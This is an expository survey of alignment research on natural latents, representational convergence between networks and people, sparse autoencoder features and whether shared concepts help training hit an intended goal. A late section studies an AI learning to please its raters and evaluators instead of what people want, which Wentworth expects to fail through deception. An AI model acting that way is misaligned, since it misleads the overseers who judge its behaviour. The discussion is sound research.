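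Suppose $X_1$ is a fair bit and $X_2$ is a copy of it. The mutual information, the Gács–Körner quantity and Wyner's quantity are then all one bit, and the bit itself is the natural latent. If we replace the copy with a fresh random bit 1% of the time, the two variables still share 0.955 bits, but the two people can't extract any information they are certain to agree on, so the Gács–Körner quantity falls to zero. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the variables share 0.531 bits, but the simplest full explanation of their correlation, in Wyner's sense, takes 0.873 bits.

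Useful natural latents are therefore approximate, and *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) works out how good the approximation can be. For any latent $\Lambda$ and any data,

$$I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) = \big[\,I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2)\,\big] + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The left side adds up the information each part gives about the concept once the other part is known. The bracket on the right is the information in the concept minus the information the parts share, and the last term is the mediation error. The figures for the median satisfy this equation, apart from rounding, because the median contains 1 bit and $1 - 3.9 + 2.9$ is close to 0.06.

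For two normally distributed measurements with correlation $\rho$, the best concept that explains everything they share leaves a gap of $\tfrac12 \log_2(1+\rho)$ bits on each side. The gap is 0.46 bits at a correlation of 0.9 and approaches half a bit as the measurements become nearly identical. It drops to zero when they are exactly identical, because either measurement can serve as the concept. The half-bit in the table has the same origin, since a second batch doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds half a bit regardless of batch length.

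Accepting some mediation error reduces the gap. At a correlation of 0.9, the larger of the two kinds of error can be reduced to 0.18 bits at best, and this minimum rises to only about 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1. The information that the measurements share grows much more, from 1.2 bits at a correlation of 0.9 to 4.5 bits at 0.999. So two observers with very similar views can share a concept whose error is small compared with how much it tells them, but two with weakly related views may have no shared concept worth using.

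These results use a more lenient measure of redundancy than Theorem 2. Their measure includes only what the other part would add about the concept, whereas the theorem's includes all the remaining uncertainty about the concept, including any random noise in it. A latent that meets the lenient standard is called *stochastic*, and one that meets the strict standard is called *deterministic*. Strict errors are never smaller than lenient ones, so the floors on lenient errors also apply to strict errors.

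Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. In the coin example, the bias is a stochastic latent, and a deterministic substitute is whichever tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the first batch's share of heads. They published a proof in 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy report that they spent about 20 hours on the proof and found a fatal flaw in one step. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the claim, and the page for the original proof lists a new one under the date 11 August 2026. If the new proof holds up, researchers can search data for stochastic natural latents, which are easier to test for, and know that a deterministic one exists with comparable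 errors.

### Learners whose predictions differ slightly

Theorem 2 allows errors in mediation and redundancy but assumes exact agreement on the probabilities of the data. Wentworth (2024) shows in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that a small disagreement about these probabilities can make the translation fail completely.

A hypothetical channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. If it works, the output equals the input, and the natural latent is the million-bit message. If it is broken, the output is independent of the input, and the natural latent is empty. Alice gives the broken case a probability of $2^{-50}$, and Bob gives the working case that same probability.

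Alice's and Bob's distributions are about 50 bits apart in KL divergence, the standard measure of distance between distributions, in either direction. That is tiny compared with the million-bit message. The message is a natural latent under Alice's distribution and the empty variable is one under Bob's, each with an error of about $10^6 \times 2^{-50}$ bits, or a billionth of a bit. Yet the two latents differ by a million bits, and as the message gets longer, this difference grows exponentially relative to the disagreement between the distributions.

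Readers of the post questioned whether this is a defect. A short report of one decisive experiment can lead neuroscientists to replace one theory of the brain with another, so perhaps a small update should be able to change a learner's concepts. Alice and Bob would also not disagree for long. If the channel works, a single message and its matching output provide about a million bits of evidence, far more than Bob's 50-bit prejudice. The counterexample is therefore most worrying when the learners rarely see the evidence that would settle their disagreement.

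Wentworth suggests several repairs. One is to build each latent by *resampling*, drawing each part of the data afresh given the other parts. Resampled latents for two similar distributions do match approximately, but the bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. Another is to judge both learners' latents against the true distribution of the environment instead of the learners' own beliefs. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell add that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, which weights hypotheses by the length of the programs that express them, doesn't have this problem.

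### Who divides the data into parts?

Alice and Bob also have to agree on what $X_1$ and $X_2$ are. In the training data for the four-bit version of CoinRun, the coin and end bits always match. If Alice uses these as her two parts, they share one bit, which is the natural latent. If Bob instead uses the coin bit and the bit *same*, which is on when coin and end agree, his parts share nothing, because *same* is always on in training. His natural latent is then a constant. Goodman's grue puzzle therefore also applies to the choice of parts.

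This is one of the main criticisms that Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) make in *Natural Abstractions*, a review that formalises and criticises Wentworth's earlier theorems. They separate two hypotheses. The natural abstraction hypothesis says that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, while the *redundant information hypothesis* gives a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. Someone could accept the first and reject the second.

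Wentworth replied that we can get the division into variables from physics. Causes act locally, so patches of space and time are the obvious parts, and a variable that scrambles together five distant patches is unreasonable. Re-encoding each patch separately is harmless because it doesn't change what information the patch contains. Physicists who try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction face the same choice of variables, and several of them also rely on spatial locality.

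The critics weren't convinced that locality is enough. Physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre. This description is reasonable, but every variable in it depends on all the particles. Many small local changes can also add up to one that mixes the whole system.

Locality is a better answer for cameras and gases than for data with no obvious layout in space. A learner that reads text could divide it by word, sentence, document or author, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one of these over another. Two learners that divide the text differently may have different natural latents.

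### Encoding, learning and experiments

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorems available in 2023 concerned infinite limits, whereas learners form abstractions of finite systems. Wentworth agreed, and later said the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorems largely answer this objection, since they apply to two finite parts and give explicit error bounds.

Another gap remains because the abstractability claim requires summaries much smaller than the system, but a natural latent needn't be small. The natural latent of the working channel is a million bits long, half the length of the data. Wentworth once assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that constraints which hold with certainty are low-dimensional in practice, but he conceded to his critics that this is arguably false in general.

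The theory also doesn't cover how a learner encodes a concept, which Wentworth accepted as a fair criticism. Two natural latents over the same data are the same only up to an invertible re-encoding, and such a re-encoding changed which goal a biased learner favoured in the four-bit example. Two learners can therefore share a concept in the sense of Theorem 2 even if one represents it as a single feature and the other as a complicated function of many features.

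Alice and Bob are idealised too, because they have already learned the right probabilities and their latents account for all the dependence between the parts. The theorem doesn't cover how much data or computation this takes, or whether training a network produces it. A network that only has to choose good actions may never model most of what two parts of its input share, and a concept missing from its hidden variables can't be a function of them.

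Experiments could show whether the idealisation matters, and Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that nobody had run a major test almost two years after Wentworth announced his project. He replied that he had run relatively simple checks on small networks trained on images of handwritten digits, and that he was still working out the details that make it hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. The critics thought more precision would have got him to useful results faster. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell warned that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably confused about both natural abstractions and language.

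## How far do networks and people share concepts in practice?

Few studies have tested natural latents directly, but many have compared the internal representations of trained networks with one another and with those of people. Most of these comparisons test whether two systems arrange the same inputs in the same way. Two systems can do that without sharing any particular concept that could appear in a goal. Work published in 2026 has also changed the evidence on how similar the arrangements are.

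### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. In their analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and a capable enough network would learn about the same reality from either.

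A network represents an input as a long list of numbers. We can't compare two networks' lists directly, because each network could rotate its numbers into a different order or mixture and lose nothing. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network places close together. For each of $n$ inputs, they find its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network and measure how many neighbours the two lists share:

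$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)|}{k}.$$

Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the list of neighbours of input $i$ in network $A$. A score of 1 means the networks share every neighbour.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision networks, those that could solve more tasks also had more similar representations. They also gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision networks and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of captions matched the vision networks' arrangement of images. But the score for this match reached only 0.16, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

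They suggest three reasons for convergence. Each new task rules out some representations, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and simplicity bias steers them away from needlessly complicated ones. For an idealised world they also have a proof. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. Apart from a constant, the similarity it should assign to them is

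$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If two events each make up 10% of observations, they would form 1% of nearby pairs by chance. If they actually form 4%, the ratio of actual to chance frequency is 4. When every event has exactly one image and one caption, this ratio is the same for images and captions, so a network trained on either learns the same similarities.

Real images and captions don't match one to one, because a caption omits most of what is in a picture and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They expect agreement to be limited to the information that images and text share. They also expect special-purpose systems not to follow the trend, because a narrow task may have shortcuts that don't work elsewhere. An agent trained on a single game, such as CoinRun, is closer to that case than a language model is.

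### Scores that grow with the network

Larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes.

The width of a network is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent an input. Long random lists are nearly at right angles to one another, so two unrelated wide networks will each place all inputs about equally far apart, and they will score as similar on a measure that compares all the distances at once. On one popular measure of this kind, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score expected by chance grows with the ratio of network width to number of inputs. The neighbour score is much less vulnerable to this problem, because the score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours among $n$ inputs, whatever the width. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs,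 that is about 0.01.

Depth affects the reported score because researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs and two 30-layer networks have 900, and the highest of 900 chance scores is usually greater than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image has a random partner, and recomputing everything, including the choice of the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they have a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

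$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a raw score of 0.5 becomes zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same images and captions as Huh and colleagues. They asked how closely a language model's similarity to the vision networks tracked its ability.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, corrected |
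|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | all similarities at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | overall shape, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score | which inputs are close | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in overall shape mostly disappeared, but the trend in neighbours survived. Networks also differed in how far away they placed the neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that capable networks converge on which items are near each other. They present it as a refinement, since networks that shared the whole arrangement would share neighbours too.

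In September, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. They find each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and count the links that two networks' trees share. After correction, tree agreement also rose with ability, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score.

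A stricter version of the test also requires the distances to match. A shared link counts in full if its length is the same in both networks after rescaling, and counts for less the more the lengths differ. A parameter sets how quickly the weight falls. If two lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its weight at the most lenient setting, 39% at the next, and almost nothing at the one after that. The average scores fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of their original values for neighbours, and to 83%, 35% and 5.5% for trees. Some fall is inevitable, because the stricter settings require almost exact agreement. It is more informative that the advantage of more capable networks also faded as the requirement tightened.

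So relations converge much more than distances do. The correlation of 0.968 is weaker evidence that relations converge *globally* than it seems, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore local, and the two measures necessarily overlap. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

### Cars in the same pose, or the same model of car

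In a collection of 1,024 images, the nearest picture to a red hatchback may be a lorry, because there is nothing closer. The lorry can be the nearest match in both a vision network and a language model even if the two organise cars in completely different ways. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection. With more cars to match, the nearest in the vision network might be one in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model might be a caption about the same model of car, and the two would no longer agree.

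The vision and language networks' lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped by 0.135 with 1,024 images, but by only 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbour, the overlap fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Two networks of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection grew by the same amount, so the measure itself didn't cause the drop. Agreement between vision and language held steady only when the neighbourhood was always the nearest 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is agreement about broad categories.

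Richer captions narrowed the gap between vision and language networks, but on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into a thousand classes, agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Networks of the same kind ordered the images within a class consistently, with six language models agreeing at 0.94 to 0.98, but vision and language networks ordered them differently. Koepke and colleagues compare this difference to the separate perceptual worlds of a tick and a bat, which the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called *Umwelten*.

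A goal about cars in general uses a grouping that vision and language networks seem to share, but a goal that depends on the difference between two similar cars needs fine structure, where the networks differ. Much of this difference probably comes from the data, since networks that receive the same kind of input agree far more. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents also assumes that both learners predict the same data. High average agreement over many images doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular category, so two networks could score well overall and still represent coins differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have no consensus on what the shared representation would be.

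### The same reading of a problem, different answers

A goal has to influence what a system does, but most similarity studies compare networks' representations without testing how the networks use them. Usama and Chang (*Convergence Without Understanding*, 2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They trained a classifier to predict from each layer's activity whether the model would answer correctly, and divided each model at the first layer where the classifier did better than chance. The average similarity between two models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

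The raw scores have the weakness that Gröger and colleagues describe, because the models are thousands of numbers wide and there were only 800 problems. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity comes from the design. Width can hardly explain the drop from 0.875 to 0.274, though, since a language model normally has the same width in all its layers. It is less clear whether the drop reflects different reasoning, because late layers prepare the next word and each family of models has its own vocabulary, which could account for some of the difference.

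Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. Models that fail in similar ways also get higher similarity scores, so a high score is not evidence that they share a true picture of the world.

Usama and Chang also tested whether information that models share affects their answers. A classifier trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66% accuracy, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the classifier relied on, between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers changed. They tested only linear directions, and other parts of the network may have carried the same information. Still, finding a concept in a network's activity doesn't show that the concept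 affects its output. If a language model represents honesty but its answers don't depend on that representation, honesty is not part of its goal.

Planning systems offer a more direct test. A *world model* predicts what will happen next in an environment, and an agent can use these predictions to choose actions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models for five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and pushing an object into place. The predictor had the same design each time, but its view of the scene came from different vision networks, which stayed fixed.

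At first, the predictors usually agreed with each other less than the vision networks that fed them did. During training, the predictors fed by transformers often became more alike, but not by copying the vision networks' arrangement. The predictor fed by ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed different. It was also much worse at planning, with a 26% success rate on the pushing task against 90% for the best predictor, so its difference could come from its design or from not having learned the task well.

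Li and colleagues then joined the early layers of one predictor to the late layers of another, with a small trained network in between to translate. Several of these hybrids lost little of their planning ability. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the late layers used the other predictor's features. However, the translating network may have computed something that the early layers left implicit.

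### Do autoencoders find the same features twice?

Neighbour lists don't show which features produce them. Sparse autoencoders do produce a list of features, each with examples a person can read, and Wang and colleagues found their "toxic persona" this way. If networks shared concepts, we might hope that their lists would match.

Even for a single network, sparse autoencoders can find different features depending on their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same activity of the same language model, changing only those weights. In one case, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. One older type of autoencoder was more stable than the most advanced type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features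 are a useful way of dividing up the network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar one in another autoencoder. The stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions. Each unstable feature mattered little on its own, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

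The unstable features still had some structure, however. Suppose a network uses two directions together, so that any point on the plane they span has a meaning. An autoencoder can describe that plane with many different pairs of directions, so one run might pick north and east while another picks north-east and south-east. In artificial data with known true features, Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders could reliably recover such a group of directions as a whole while differing on the individual directions. The pairs (coin, end) and (coin, *same*) from the four-bit example also carry identical information, but the choice between them changed which single-feature goal fit the data.

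Comparisons across networks give a similar result. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the spaces spanned by sparse autoencoder features are similar in different language models, a weaker claim than that the individual features match. Among vision networks, Huh and colleagues point to "Rosetta Neurons", single units that respond to the same pattern in a range of networks. More data may not settle the question, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder can work well without learning reproducible features. *SharedSAE* (2026) instead proposes building the sharing in, with one dictionary of features for several language models.

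For a goal, it matters whether a feature reappears with a new random seed and whether changing it changes the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues showed the effect on behaviour for the toxic persona in steering experiments. A feature that appears in only one autoencoder, and that a person labelled after reading its top examples, is much weaker evidence that the network has the corresponding concept.

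### Comparing networks with people

We can check whether networks divide the world as people do by comparing them with people's brains and judgements. In the simple case of colour, they seem to. Huh and colleagues repeated an earlier finding that the distances between colour words in language models closely match the differences people see between the colours, even though the models were trained only on text. They got a similar map of the colours from how often colours occur together in photographs.

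López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used brain scans from people who were reading, listening or watching. In 22 of them, the researchers gave a network the same material and fitted a linear formula to predict the brain's activity from the network's. Several studies found that larger language models predicted brain activity better. But when one group compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. Another group found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, did nearly as well as models trained on billions. The evidence says little about whether networks and people share concepts, although López-Cardona and colleagues read it as support for convergence. The fitted formula may select any part of the network's activity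 that tracks the brain's, including parts the network doesn't use.

Similarity judgements are closer to concepts. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures, for example a dog, a wolf and a chair, and picks the one that doesn't belong. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. Because people disagree, even an ideal predictor would match only about 67% of the choices in a large collection of such judgements. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) found that a vision network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, and others badly, such as royal or sports-related objects.

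This is some evidence against the idea that bigger networks become more like people as well as more like one another. But Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that a linear adjustment, fitted to people's choices, brought the networks much closer to people on other sets of pictures. So the networks already contained most of the information behind the human groupings but weighted it differently.

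In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues made this adjustment permanent. They fitted a teacher network to human choices, used it to produce human-like similarity judgements for a much larger set of images, and trained existing vision networks to match those judgements. The retrained networks agreed better with people on several kinds of similarity test, from broad categories to fine distinctions, and performed better on unfamiliar images.

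People's choices can thus change which pictures a network represents as similar, at least when the pictures show objects. It is harder to say whether this would work for a concept like "honest answer", since people disagree more about what counts as one and can't always recognise one when they see it. The odd-one-out task also measures only general similarity, so two systems that both rate a dog as more like a wolf than like a chair could still differ on which animals count as dogs.

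### Inputs that only the network confuses

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why no similarity score can settle where such a boundary lies. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. The state might mean "dog", with the horse as a mistake, or it might mean "dog, or horse in bad light", with no mistake. The state's correlation with the world fits both readings. Landau and Keren think the state's meaning depends on what the rest of the system uses it for.

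An experimenter can narrow the possibilities by searching for inputs that a network treats alike although people wouldn't, such as horses that it treats like dogs. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this systematically. In colour vision, metamers are mixtures of light that differ physically but look the same. To make one for a network, they recorded its activity at some layer for a natural picture or sound, then altered noise until it produced matching activity at that layer. If the network ignored the same things as people do, people should still be able to recognise the result.

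People often couldn't recognise metamers made to match a natural picture's activations in a network's late layers. Training networks to withstand tiny adversarial changes to their inputs made the metamers more recognisable but didn't remove the gap. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, and the ones they did recognise were largely the ones people recognised. So the network had learned to ignore some differences that people and other networks don't ignore when doing the same task. Any goal defined over that layer alone must score the natural picture and its metamer alike. The experiment shows that networks and people group images differently, but it doesn't measure how often this would matter, since metamers are made deliberately and a network may never receive anything like them outside the laboratory.

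A second kind of mismatch involves features that people can't see and networks use constantly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider features that help to predict a label. Let $y$ be $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. A feature $f$ is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, and robustly useful if it stays positive under the worst change $\delta$ from some permitted set:

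$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

A feature is *non-robust* if it is useful but not robustly useful. For example, a feature might average $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats, but an imperceptible change to a photograph can move it by 2. Such a feature works well for classifying ordinary photographs but fails on ones an adversary has altered.

To test whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly until a standard network assigned them to some other class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, nearly every photograph now had the wrong label. A new network trained only on these photographs correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled ones, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. In a harder version, the photographs from each class were all relabelled as one particular other class, so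 the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network trained on these still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

The fresh network must have learned something from the invisible changes that also held for real photographs. An image altered to fool one network often fools others because the networks have picked up the same features. Networks can therefore come to share features that people don't have, so agreement between networks is poor evidence that they agree with us.

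How alien these features are is disputed. Whether a feature counts as "non-robust" depends on which changes are permitted, and the researchers chose changes too small for people to notice, so the label reflects human eyesight as much as the feature. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were far less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of images, than to classifiers. They argue that the features are more like shortcuts that one kind of training rewards than natural categories that people have overlooked. Either way, a network trained as a classifier can base its judgements on these features, and a goal that depended on those judgements would then depend on the features too.

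### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became stronger than any human chess player by playing only against itself, so it could not have picked up human concepts from human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found that many standard human chess concepts could be recovered from its internal activity. The fixed rules of chess may lead any strong player to the same ideas.

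Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what was left over. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They searched AlphaZero's activity for directions that separate the lines of play it chose from worse ones it considered.
2. They kept the directions that AlphaZero's own games explained better than human games did.
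3. They kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions, so that its moves improved on new positions of the same kind.
4. They gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these directions, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then tested them on new puzzles.

All four grandmasters did better on the new puzzles than they had before seeing the solutions. So people can begin to learn a concept that is new to them, even if no one has a word for it. Chess makes this unusually easy, because AlphaZero can supply any number of clear examples and the players were among the best in the world.

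The study had only four players, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this style of puzzle. Players who improved may also have learned a different rule that leads to the same moves, since a handful of puzzles fits more than one concept, just as training data fits more than one goal. Schut and colleagues also discarded every direction that the weaker AlphaZero couldn't learn, so the study provides little evidence about how many of the program's concepts a human student couldn't learn.

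## Would shared concepts narrow the set to the intended goal, and would alien ones widen it?

Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, and networks trained on pictures or text group many things roughly as people do. If a network already has a concept that matches the intended goal, its designers may need only enough data to pick out that concept, rather than enough to build the goal from scratch.

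### Pointing at a concept the network already has

Wentworth made this argument in 2020 in *Alignment By Default*. He starts with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model contains all the information about what those people value, but designers who wanted to use those values as a goal would still have to find them among the molecules. Networks that learn to predict their data seem easier to work with, because many of them have a single unit or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction. He expects "human" to be one too, and human values to be part of what that concept summarises.

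He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values. Developers would then train the system further on data about what people want, and it could score well by using that representation directly. He puts the chance of this second step at 10–20% if the first succeeds. The combined chance is 7–14%, consistent with his overall figure of about 10%, which he roughly halves for the long term. These are one researcher's guesses, but readers can judge the argument without them.

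Existing concepts could greatly reduce the data needed to identify the intended goal. Suppose a network has a million concepts that could each serve as its goal, all equally likely, and the intended goal is one of them. If every example rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 examples are enough. By contrast, in the four-bit version of CoinRun, a learner that could adopt any set of observations as its goal needed to see all 16 labels.

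Language models do pick up existing concepts this quickly. GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler after training on only ninety harmless answers that matched his biography, because it already had the concept. This supports Wentworth's mechanism, but it gives no reason to expect a model to pick up the intended concept.

### How much data is too much?

Designers only have data on what some process recorded, such as raters' judgements, not on what people want. A system that learned to predict the process would fit the data better than one that pursued what people want. Wentworth hopes the data are too noisy for the system to learn to predict the process. They would have to be good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal how the designers collected the data. He concedes that there may be no data that meet both conditions.

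Marty and colleagues' compression account, which adds up the bits for describing a rule and for correcting its predictions, gives a way to work out the size of the window. Suppose three rules have these costs:

| Rule | Bits to describe | Bits wasted per example |
|---|---|---|
| Be agreeable | 10 | 0.15 |
| Do what people want | 20 | 0.05 |
| Do what the raters will approve | 520 | 0 |

"Be agreeable" has the lowest total description length up to 100 examples, "do what people want" has the lowest from 100 to 10,000, and "do what the raters will approve" has the lowest after that. "Do what people want" stays lowest over a hundredfold range because the raters' habits take so long to describe.

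But a model that has read a great deal about people has probably read about raters too. If it could describe "what the raters will approve" in 20 bits, that rule would beat "do what people want" from the first example, and there would be no window. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how pretraining can simplify both the intended goal and its rival. Whether the window exists depends on which is simpler after pretraining.

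Wentworth thinks developers might find suitable training data by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to do what the developers want. He expects this to fail mainly through deception, which needn't be deliberate, because developers would be selecting systems that look right to them.

### The rivals are human concepts too

When a learner's goals are functions of concepts that people share, instead of pixels, many goals that nobody could describe are excluded. "The coin" and "the end of the level" both remain, because a person can name one as easily as the other. Sharing a concept puts the intended goal in the hypothesis class but doesn't remove the other goals that fit the training data.

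The same is true of "the true answer" and "the answer the evaluator will approve". Friedl and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem assuming that an AI system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that a question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. So training can produce a system that imitates its evaluator even if the system and its developers share every concept.

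Shared concepts do help designers find data that would separate the goals. Someone who suspects that an agent is heading for the end of the level rather than the coin can put the coin elsewhere. If the rival goal were a pattern that people couldn't perceive, designers could only vary the levels at random and hope to break its correlation with the coin. Shared concepts help less when the rival goal is the evaluator's approval, because designers can name that goal but may be unable to label the cases that would rule it out.

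### Learning from fewer examples

Experiments have tested whether human-like representations help networks learn from little data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, begin with a theory of a teacher and a student. The teacher sees a new object and describes it through comparisons, such as "it is closer to the dog than to the chair". The student interprets each comparison in its own representation, which disagrees with the teacher's on a share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons. Each answer then carries

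$$C(\varepsilon) = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information, and the student needs at least $1/C(\varepsilon)$ times as many comparisons as one that always agrees with the teacher. That is about 1.9 times as many if they disagree on 10% of comparisons and 8.4 times as many if they disagree on 30%. At 50%, the answers are useless. Beyond that point, the student does better again, because a student that knows most answers are reversed can flip them all. A student that disagrees 90% of the time learns as fast as one that disagrees 10% of the time.

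The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between few-shot learning and similarity to people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They compared the five models most similar to people, the five least similar and the five closest to the average. In tests of learning new image categories from 1 to 80 examples each, the most human-like models did best, and the least human-like tended to beat the average ones. The models' accuracy on unusual images followed the same pattern:

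| Test images | Most human-like | Average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Each group has only five models, and better models may be both more human-like and more accurate. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths controlled for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlations between accuracy on these images and distance from average similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.24. Similarity to people predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per category, less for pictures of clothing, and still less for handwritten digits.

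The results also match the theory less closely than they seem to. The theory puts the low point where student and teacher disagree on half of all comparisons, but the test put it at the average similarity of the 491 models, and the theory doesn't imply that these points coincide. One family of networks, BEIT, scored very low on similarity and high on few-shot learning, so the left side of the U may partly reflect the design of particular networks.

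Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that having representations similar to people's is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning from little data. A different representation can work just as well if it retains the distinctions the task requires.

### Learning what people value

The image tests used categories such as animals and household objects. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked whether human-like representations also help an agent learn what people value. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and had people rate them from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other values, including honesty and fairness. Other participants rated how similar the actions were to one another.

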